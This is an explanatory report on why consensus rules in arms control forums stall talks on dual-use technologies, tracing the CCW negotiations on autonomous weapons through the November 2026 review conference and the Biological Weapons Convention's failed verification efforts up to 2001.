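# Why consensus-based arms control forums stall on dual-use technologies

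## What does consensus mean in arms control talks, and which forums use it?

On 16 November 2026, governments opened a conference on conventional weapons in Geneva, and Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda. The other governments could not outvote Russia, however many of them disagreed. According to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), governments were under growing pressure to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without direct human intervention.

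In arms control talks, governments try to ban weapons, limit them, or agree on how states may use them. Most of the international bodies that host these talks decide by consensus, meaning a decision passes if no state formally objects. Governments have worked under this rule on autonomous weapons, inspections to detect biological weapons, weapons in outer space, and the conduct of states in cyberspace. All four subjects involve dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, so a ban or an inspection also affects legitimate activity. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 defines a biological weapon by intent, prohibiting agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same pathogen culture can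 therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme.

### The terms

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". Ebo and Prizeman (2026), both officials at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, use the same meaning for disarmament talks in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. They add that a request for a vote counts as an objection, and that a state can join consensus while disliking parts of the text. Consensus therefore requires less agreement than unanimity, where every participating state positively supports the decision.

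At a 2018 UN conference on small arms, two states objected to paragraphs that mentioned ammunition. The conference voted on those paragraphs and then on the whole outcome document, which passed by 98 votes to none. Although the final vote was unanimous, Ebo and Prizeman do not count it as consensus in the strict sense because delegations had voted on contested paragraphs.

A few objections can block consensus even when a text has very broad support. In March 2013, North Korea, Iran and Syria objected to the final text of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Delegations argued over whether overwhelming support could still count as consensus, and the president of the conference ruled that it could not. A lone objector may also have silent supporters. Ebo and Prizeman point out that states sometimes "hide behind" the one delegation that speaks up.

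A state that dislikes a text can dissociate itself from all or part of it instead of blocking it. The state lets the text pass but declares that it does not consider itself bound by the parts it rejects. A UN working group on cyber security adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025 even though the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs, complaining of references to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A state with smaller reservations can give an explanation of position, which puts its doubts on the record without rejecting any of the text.

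Diplomats often copy language from one consensus document into the next without renegotiating it. Ebo and Prizeman judge that they are less likely to do so when a state has dissociated itself from the original. Dissociation can also lead to disputes over whether there was consensus. In 2023 Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from an entire UN framework on the management of ammunition, and Russia proposed that the procedural report record a lack of consensus. It withdrew the proposal after lengthy negotiations, and the delegations agreed on a statement that the working group had adopted its final report "without a vote".

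A voting fallback is a rule that lets a majority, often two thirds, decide once attempts at consensus have failed. A mandate is the agreed instruction that sets what a negotiating body may discuss or negotiate, and for how long. The expert group on autonomous weapons, for example, had a mandate to consider possible rules for these weapons, meet for ten days a year and report to the conference that opened in November 2026.

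### Why states chose consensus

The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in 1946 in its first resolution, made decisions by majority. The Assembly gave consensus its present standing only in 1978, at its first special session on disarmament. The session's final document referred to a continuing need for "a single multilateral disarmament negotiating forum of limited size" that would decide by consensus. This forum became the Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva.

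The session left stricter decision rules in place for bodies closer to making binding commitments. It required consensus in the body that would negotiate treaties. It told the Disarmament Commission, which discusses general questions and makes recommendations, to seek consensus on matters of substance "in so far as possible". The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, kept the Assembly's ordinary rules and continued to vote.

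The main argument for this arrangement is that an agreement needs the support of the states that must carry it out. If the nuclear-armed states reject a nuclear disarmament agreement, their arsenals stay as they were. Ebo and Prizeman argue that an outcome the nuclear-weapon states opposed under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could prove impossible to implement even if every other party supported it. The argument is weaker for rules that other states can usefully follow on their own, such as a promise not to use a certain kind of weapon.

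A related aim is to keep the major military powers in the talks. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has attracted militarily significant states partly because of its consensus rule. Sceptics of any new rules on autonomous weapons have taken part in its expert group. No nuclear-weapon state took part when the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was negotiated in 2017 under rules that allowed voting. The voting rule may have contributed to their absence, but it was probably not the main reason. France, for example, objected to the substance of the treaty, which in its view ignored the role of nuclear deterrence.

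A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a government can avoid a legal obligation without a veto. Its veto in a consensus forum lets it stop other states from adopting the treaty there, and so from creating a standard by which they might later judge its conduct.

Consensus also confers legitimacy. Governments find it harder to dismiss a text as a rival bloc's project when nobody objected to it, and its language is easier to reuse. Mexico, which has become a prominent critic of this reasoning, told the First Committee in 2024 that consensus could no longer be treated as an imperative and that the veto in the CD served the interests of a few states. Ebo and Prizeman expect consensus to remain the norm, but they propose applying it more flexibly and accept that it can produce a "lowest common denominator" text.

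### The forums and their rules

| Forum | Members | Subject | Rule on paper | Rule in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament (CD) | 65 states | Disarmament treaties | Consensus for all decisions | Consensus |
| CCW review conferences | 128 countries | Conventional weapons with inhumane or indiscriminate effects | No voting rule | Consensus |
| BWC review conferences | 183 parties in 2021 | Biological weapons | Consensus first, then a two-thirds vote | Consensus |
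| UN groups of governmental experts (GGEs) | Usually 15 to 25 state-appointed experts | Topics set by the General Assembly | No formal rules of procedure | Every member must agree to the recommendations |
| UN open-ended working groups (OEWGs) | Open to all UN member states | Topics set by the General Assembly | Depends on the mandate | Usually consensus |
| UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) | More than 100 states | Civil uses of space and space law | General Assembly rules, which allow voting | Consensus |
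| General Assembly, First Committee | All 193 UN member states | Disarmament and international security | Majority voting | Frequent votes |

Under Rule 18, the Conference on Disarmament "shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus", so its members must agree on what to work on as well as on the result. The Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

The CCW arrives at consensus less directly. Its draft rules provide no voting procedure, so a decision needs the absence of objection. The CCW Review Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contain neither the word "consensus" nor the word "vote". Rule 34 only requires the conference to take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention. Article 8 covers amendments and new protocols, the separate agreements on particular weapons that states attach to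 the treaty, and it sets no majority for adopting them. The rest of the draft has the same gap. For instance, if a delegation challenges a ruling by the president, the ruling stands unless "the Conference" overrules it, and no rule explains how a divided conference would do that.

Later conferences seem to have kept this template. The report of the fifth CCW Review Conference, held in 2016, cites Rule 35 as the basis for dividing the work between two main committees, and Rule 35 has the same function in the 2006 draft. The mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons, reproduced by the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025), explicitly requires the group to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus.

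BWC review conferences, by contrast, may vote. Rule 28 of the BWC Conference's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference* sets out the steps:

1. A simple majority of those present and voting decides procedural questions and elections.
2. On matters of substance, delegates must exhaust all efforts to reach consensus before any vote.
3. If a matter of substance still comes to a vote, the president defers it for 48 hours and tries again to find agreement.
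4. The proposal then passes with two thirds of those present and voting, provided that this majority includes at least half of the participating states plus one.

Abstentions do not count as votes, which makes the last condition important. Suppose 150 states take part, with 60 voting in favour, 20 against and 70 abstaining. The proposal has three quarters of the votes cast, but it fails because it needed 76 in favour. If delegates disagree about whether a question is procedural or substantive, the president rules, and a simple majority can overturn the ruling.

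Under the written rules, then, a single state cannot veto the outcome of a BWC review conference. Revill and colleagues trace these rules to those of the NPT and report that they have stayed largely the same since. The NPT rules have the same practical weakness: they do not define when efforts at consensus are exhausted, so the presiding officer has to judge. NPT conferences have never adopted a decision by vote, because most parties think a divided outcome would carry little political weight.

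The BWC's parties also favour consensus, although their review conference rules provide for voting as a fallback. Those rules let a majority adjourn a meeting, yet in December 2001 the Fifth Review Conference decided by consensus to suspend its work for almost a year (Pearson and Sims, 2002). The preparatory committee for the 2022 review conference also chose to decide by consensus, according to documents that the Indian defence institute IDSA (2022) reproduced. The 2022 conference then created a working group on strengthening the treaty, which prepares proposals for the review conference. The group's mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt its report by consensus.

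COPUOS is one of the forums whose members could vote but choose not to. The General Assembly made it a permanent committee in 1959, and the Assembly's rules allow it to vote. Since 1962, its members have had an understanding that they will try to reach agreement without voting.

UN groups of governmental experts also work by consensus out of custom, since they have no formal rules of procedure. They officially advise the Secretary-General, but Ebo and Prizeman write that governments increasingly use them to negotiate, partly because other bodies are stuck, and that a single expert's objection has sometimes prevented a substantive report. The CCW's group on autonomous weapons has a similar name, but it is open to every party to the Convention and its mandate specifies consensus.

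Whether an open-ended working group needs consensus depends on the mandate the General Assembly gave it. The Assembly instructed the cyber group of 2021 to 2025 to "act on the basis of consensus". It asked an earlier group on nuclear disarmament only to make its "best endeavours to reach general agreement", and that group's work led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Unlike the other bodies, the General Assembly's First Committee routinely votes. At the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in 2025, the committee adopted 63 proposals, 49 of them by vote, and held another 160 votes on individual paragraphs. No single state can block a resolution there, but General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations and do not bind the states that vote for them.

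States seldom vote in arms control talks, even where they have fought for the right to do so. The parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons adopted rules that allow a decision by two-thirds majority when consensus fails, after a dispute in which some governments wanted to keep an effective veto. They made every decision at their first three meetings by consensus.

### Where an objection can stop the work

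A negotiation under consensus involves a series of decisions, and a state can object at any of them:

- The agenda, together with the rules of procedure that a meeting confirms at the start. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025), from a group that monitors disarmament meetings, suggested that earlier disputes of this kind helped explain why the CCW struggled to find a president for its 2026 conference.
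- Participation, meaning who may attend and speak. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the CCW's rules only with limits on observers, and the parties held their annual meeting informally instead, as Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported.
- The mandate. In November 2026 Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the instruction for further work on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The talks will instead continue until 2028 without a treaty mandate, as Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported. An objection can also end work that already exists: the BWC's small support unit closes if the parties fail to renew its mandate.
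- The text, where delegations place square brackets around wording that they have not accepted.
- The report, through which an expert or working group passes its conclusions to the body that created it.
- Adoption, the final decision on the finished document. At the NPT review conference of 2022, Russia broke consensus on the last day over language related to Ukraine.

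## Why have thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty negotiation?

States have raised objections at almost every one of these points in the talks on autonomous weapons. The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons, but by the end of 2026 they had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. By then they had eleven shared principles, a draft definition and a set of possible treaty provisions that no government had formally opposed. Around a hundred governments wanted to turn these into law.

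### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon attacks a target that no person has individually chosen. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, defines these weapons in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person still switches the weapon on, and may limit where it operates, for how long and against what kind of object. Sensors and software then determine what it hits and when.

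A drone that circles over an area and dives at the first radar signal matching a stored profile is an autonomous weapon by most definitions, while one that a pilot steers by video link is not. Such weapons predate the debate, as some naval guns have shot down incoming missiles automatically since about 1980. Newer systems recognise vehicles or people with the same kinds of cameras, chips and software that civilian drones carry. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, but says there has been no widespread rollout.

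### From the first meeting to a draft

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments to halt work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. That November the CCW's parties decided to hold an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the 2016 review conference set up a formal group of governmental experts. The group first met in November 2017, after an earlier session that year was cancelled because some governments had not paid their contributions.

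In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Another principle is that measures under the CCW should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomy. None of the principles creates a new obligation, which helps explain why every government accepted them.

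Many governments went to the December 2021 review conference hoping for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia, the United States, India and others opposed one. The conference renewed the expert group and instructed it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). When the group met in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda, and delegates had to talk informally.

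In November 2023 the parties agreed on a more specific task for the group, which had until the end of 2026 to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument, again by consensus. They left open what kind of instrument it would be. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech that the Government of the Netherlands published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Supporters of a treaty could read "elements of an instrument" as the outline of one, while opponents could point out that the instrument might turn out to be a set of voluntary guidelines.

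In den Bosch used a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records provisional agreement on some formulations, with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could therefore accept a paragraph in one session and reopen it in the next. The group's parent body gave it little political help. The parties' 2024 annual meeting was informal, and their November 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. They skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, which set the dates for 2026.

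In March 2026 Belgium warned the group against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported. On 31 August, In den Bosch opened the last session by telling delegates that their mandate required a set of elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). A majority supported his draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions.

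Another United Nations transcript (2026) records In den Bosch telling the conference's preparatory committee that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes what was lost to reach that consensus. The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Earlier drafts had covered all international law, but the final version refers only to international humanitarian law, so it omits the human rights law that governs police use of force outside war. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, nevertheless judged the remaining text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

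### What governments disagree about

The word "lethal" has been in the title of the talks from the start, and the rolling text kept it. Critics of the word say that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it. The laws of war also protect people from injury and civilian buildings from destruction, so a rule limited to lethal systems might not cover an autonomous drone designed to destroy vehicles. Supporters answer that the parties gave the group a mandate only on lethal systems.

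A second argument concerns the verb "identify". The rolling text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The ICRC's definition has no equivalent of "identify". If an operator marks a column of tanks on a map and the software then chooses which tank to strike and when, the system is autonomous in the ICRC's sense, because the machine has selected and attacked a target. Under the rolling text, a government could argue that the operator identified the target and that the system therefore falls outside the definition. The US Defense Department's directive refers only to weapons that "select and engage" targets, so at least one military power already uses the broader wording.

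Governments also differ over what human control requires. The ICRC and many states want "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it holds that a commander can exercise judgement when setting a weapon's task, without supervising each strike. Drafts of the rolling text combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and tied the phrase to practical limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation. Russia has argued that each state should decide for itself what form control takes. Whatever phrase it used, a treaty would have to specify whether formal control is enough when, for example, an operator has five seconds to cancel each strike by a drone swarm.

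How much the other disputes matter depends on whether existing law is sufficient. Under international humanitarian law, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. All sides accept that these duties cover autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia conclude that no new law is needed. According to the legal news service Jurist, a majority of governments reply that the existing rules were written for human decisions. Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on the situation at the moment of attack, but with an autonomous weapon the last human judgement may come hours earlier, from someone who does not know what the target will be.

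Opponents of a treaty can argue that whoever launches a weapon is responsible for it, regardless of the technology inside, and that a ban might rule out systems more accurate than a frightened soldier. This is a serious argument, but it fits poorly with the deletion of references to predictability and traceability in September 2026. Existing law is enough only if commanders can foresee roughly what a weapon will do and investigators can find out afterwards why it struck. The deleted references would have put those requirements in writing.

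### Where the main states stand

The United States has changed its position the most. It voted for the UN General Assembly's first two resolutions on these weapons, in 2023 and 2024, and against the next two. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes a senior diplomat as saying that the American position hardened further in the six months to September 2026. Washington wants something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. It formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the draft text, and one diplomat took this as a sign that it was still trying to reach consensus.

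Russia opposes binding rules and has voted against all four resolutions. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests within the consensus framework. Israel also opposes binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Le Poidevin reported that India and Turkey share the American view that existing law provides a framework. India has long held that the CCW is the right forum and that a treaty would be premature.

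China's position is further from the majority's than it sounds. In 2018 it called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition listed several features, including that the weapon could not be switched off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would leave almost everything now in development untouched, including China's own systems.

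On the other side, 42 states declared in September 2025 that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (reproduced in Sharing4Good, *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*). A joint paper that the United Nations (2025) published that November described the text as still "a work in progress" but good enough to fulfil the group's mandate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on this basis by August 2026, including 66 parties to the CCW.

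In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then formally proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Negotiators would decide the prohibitions, starting from the elements agreed in September. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, expected the United States and Russia to press for voluntary measures, a consensus rule and no firm deadline.

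### New York and the REAIM summits

The treaty's supporters had already taken the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
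| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Completion of the CCW group's elements, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly went on to adopt the first three, by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6.

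Ninety-six states attended two days of consultations in May 2025. The consultations were open to all 193 UN members, including those outside the CCW, and covered human rights, ethics and the risk of an arms race as well as the laws of war. They did not become a rival negotiation. At the consultations, in den Bosch read the CCW mandate aloud, and the Assembly's next two resolutions sent the matter back to Geneva.

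On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). They could have used the same majority to open negotiations in New York, but they chose the CCW, where any of the five opponents that belonged to it could block negotiations. Presumably they wanted to keep the countries that build most of these weapons in the talks.

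Governments have also tried a looser format. The Netherlands and South Korea launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting. The hosts present a non-binding text, and each government chooses whether to endorse it, so unanimous agreement is not needed. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, at The Hague in February 2023. At Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China did.

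At the REAIM summits, unlike in the CCW, no state could block a text. Each summit produced one, but support fell as the texts became more detailed, and the largest military powers dropped out. The CCW's decision rule therefore cannot be the cause of those powers' reluctance, but it does determine whether their reluctance also stops everyone else.

### The review conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement, and the expert group's mandate ran out that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the new mandate, circulated a draft on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of 2028. This gave negotiators a year longer than the seven states had proposed.

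The first obstacle was a procedural dispute over the speaking rights of observers. Russia objected above all to those of the European Union, which had often used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November had ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observers confined to a single slot at the end of the day, speaking "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to the conditions, so it and Russia, the two main opponents of a treaty, were not acting together on every point.

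Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference itself on Monday 16 November. Delegates still discussed the mandate during the week, partly in closed meetings. A clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots published a tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist notes that the figure included states that were merely open to negotiating one.

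Løvold's account of the last two days is the most detailed in print. It comes from a supporter of the treaty, but news agency reports agree with it on the outcome. The wording changed as follows:

| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Square brackets around all the operative parts, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
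| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
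| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Each change answered an objection and made the next change easier. Once "instrument" had replaced "protocol", nobody had promised a treaty, and delegates moved on to arguing about whether the instrument would at least contain prohibitions. On Thursday they were already debating whether it should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This was the old dispute over whether existing law suffices, now conducted as a debate about drafting.

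Russia did most of the visible blocking. On Friday it repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States had less need to object. As the Friday evening deadline approached, Russian and American delegates gathered around the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni. Nobody can know what the United States would have done if Russia had given way at 2:00, but three weeks earlier the United States had voted against a resolution calling for negotiations. It may well have been one of the states that Ebo and Prizeman describe as hiding behind a lone objector.

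The talks ended on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Governments will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is finished.

### A step forward or an empty mandate?

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

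The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said governments had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

The successive mandates give some support to the Swiss view. In 2021 the group was to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". From 2027 it is to elaborate the instrument itself. The task has advanced, and the group could still produce a draft protocol. But the 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", and the legal status of the instrument is as open as it was in 2023. A government that wants no binding rules has conceded nothing that it cannot take back in 2028. The critics are closer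 to right on the question that mattered most in November, whether anyone had agreed to negotiate law.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol, but the majority accepted one. Frederico Meyer, an ambassador from Brazil, which belonged to the group of seven, explained why on the last day: "We cannot leave the table with empty hands". Without a decision, the expert group would have lapsed, ending the only process in which all the main military powers took part. Russia could accept that outcome more easily than Brazil. This difference, as much as the veto, explains why the larger side made nearly all the concessions on the final night.

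The technology seems to explain only part of the deadlock. Definitions took up years of the talks, and the words "identify" and "lethal" could still cause trouble in a treaty. But the group had found wording on most of these questions by September 2026, and in the last hours Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", objections a state could raise about any weapon. The CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995 but has adopted no new protocol since 2003, when it adopted one on unexploded munitions left behind after wars. Under a voting rule the majority would almost certainly have obtained its mandate, but the votes of Russia, the United States and Israel in New York suggest that they would not have joined the resulting treaty.

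### What has followed

The failure has strengthened calls for a process outside the CCW. Løvold wrote on the day the conference ended that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere. A week earlier, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties that banned landmines and cluster munitions. The ICRC has repeated its call for binding rules.

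These calls come from campaigners and humanitarian organisations, but a new process would need the support of governments. One or more governments could host negotiations, or a majority in the General Assembly could open them. Such a majority might exist, given the 163 votes in October, but those states were voting for talks in the CCW. Some of them would probably hesitate to start a treaty process that the United States, Russia and perhaps China would stay out of, especially while the expert group has two years left.

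## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention still have no verification system?

Unlike the CCW's parties, who have never agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, the BWC's parties spent six years negotiating inspections to detect biological weapons. Their chairman presented a complete draft in March 2001, but the United States rejected it four months later. A second attempt began in 2022 with more modest aims. When its last scheduled week of meetings began on 7 December 2026, the hardest paragraphs were still unresolved.

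### What the treaty bans and why compliance is hard to check

Under Article I of the BWC, states may not develop, produce or keep biological agents without a peaceful purpose, or weapons designed to deliver them. Analysts call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, points out that the criterion extends the ban to pathogens nobody has yet discovered. But an inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory freezer must still work out its purpose to know whether it violates the treaty.

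The treaty leaves its parties to check each other's compliance. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult it under Article V, or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI, where any permanent member can veto the request. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) describes the results of later additions, such as voluntary declarations about laboratories, as modest and mixed. None of this stopped the Soviet Union from secretly running a very large weapons programme after it joined the treaty. When anthrax broke out near one of its facilities in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the facility had done weapons work.

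Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare the quantity of material that enters a plant with the quantity that leaves. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) explains that this works badly in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. A vial of starter culture can become a tankful within days, so an inspector can learn very little from a missing gram. Ward adds that a few kilograms of an agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that a single room could hold the equipment to make it. A government would not need a stockpile, because it could keep small cultures and take over an ordinary pharmaceutical plant when it wanted a weapon.

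The evidence is also easy to destroy. Heat or disinfectant kills a culture, and manufacturers sterilise their fermenters between batches anyway, so a clean tank is not evidence of a violation.

### From a technical study to a mandate

In 1991 many of the parties wanted to start negotiating inspections. The United States refused, arguing that no international body could verify compliance, but it accepted a technical study. A group of government experts known as VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993. Its *Summary Report* (1993) assesses 21 possible measures, from surveys of scientific publications to sampling on site, against six criteria. According to a summary on the Federation of American Scientists website (FAS, 1993), the experts concluded that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" by making national activities more transparent. They also agreed that no single measure was reliable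 enough by itself.

Ward considers these findings vague, but they kept verification under discussion until Bill Clinton's administration took office and changed American policy. The new administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification in the strict sense, but thought greater openness might deter violations.

A special conference in September 1994 then set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals. Its mandate covered "possible verification measures" for inclusion, "as appropriate, in a legally binding instrument" (Dando and Whitby, 2025). Governments had agreed on the mandate by including each side's demands. Western states wanted measures to promote compliance. Russia insisted on definitions and "objective criteria", and the Non-Aligned Movement, which mostly represents developing countries, insisted on measures to promote peaceful cooperation. Since the group worked by consensus,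 any of them could later hold up the whole protocol until it was satisfied with its part.

### Six years of brackets

The Ad Hoc Group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador. Western governments wanted states to declare their most relevant facilities and let inspectors visit a random selection of them. Any party would also be able to request an investigation of a suspicious site or disease outbreak. Delegates wrote their competing versions into a rolling text, which grew to 343 pages, with square brackets around the many passages still in dispute.

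Russia proposed to define more than a dozen terms from the treaty, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". It also wanted to set quantities of pathogens below which inspectors would presume a facility was complying. Such a threshold would simplify an inspector's job, but it could also protect a weapons programme, because a few grams can seed a large culture. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation for most of the talks, suspected Russia of shielding ongoing illegal work.

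The longest-running argument is about trade. Article X of the BWC gives its parties a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, while Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. An order for a fermenter can fall under both. Exporting states decide for themselves which orders to license, and many coordinate their controls through the Australia Group, an informal club. Many developing countries regard a refused licence as discrimination. They were prepared to discuss inspections, but in return they wanted easier access to technology, and money for laboratories and training.

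Iran, India, Pakistan and China led work on the most far-reaching version of this bargain. An exporting state would have to grant a licence if the buyer's government promised peaceful use. If the state refused, the buyer could appeal to a panel of experts, whose majority decision would be binding. The parties would also have to dissolve existing export control groups.

Ward is openly hostile to these proposals, but his practical objection is hard to answer. A government that suspected the buyer would have to prove its case to the panel, and might have to reveal its intelligence sources to do so. But countries had more than commercial reasons to want the technology. Better laboratories and disease surveillance help a country contain both natural and deliberate outbreaks, which makes biological weapons less effective.

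Western states also disagreed among themselves. The European Union wanted broad declarations and a strong inspectorate, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials in Washington argued from 1995 to 2000 over whether that model suited biology.

### The chair's text and the American rejection

On 30 March 2001 Tóth produced a 218-page compromise text to replace the bracketed draft. Chairs had broken deadlocks in the talks on chemical weapons and nuclear tests the same way. Tóth's text provided for declarations, visits and investigations, but it gave little to Russia on thresholds or to Iran on export controls.

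States complained at once. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. On 4 May, a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the rolling text.

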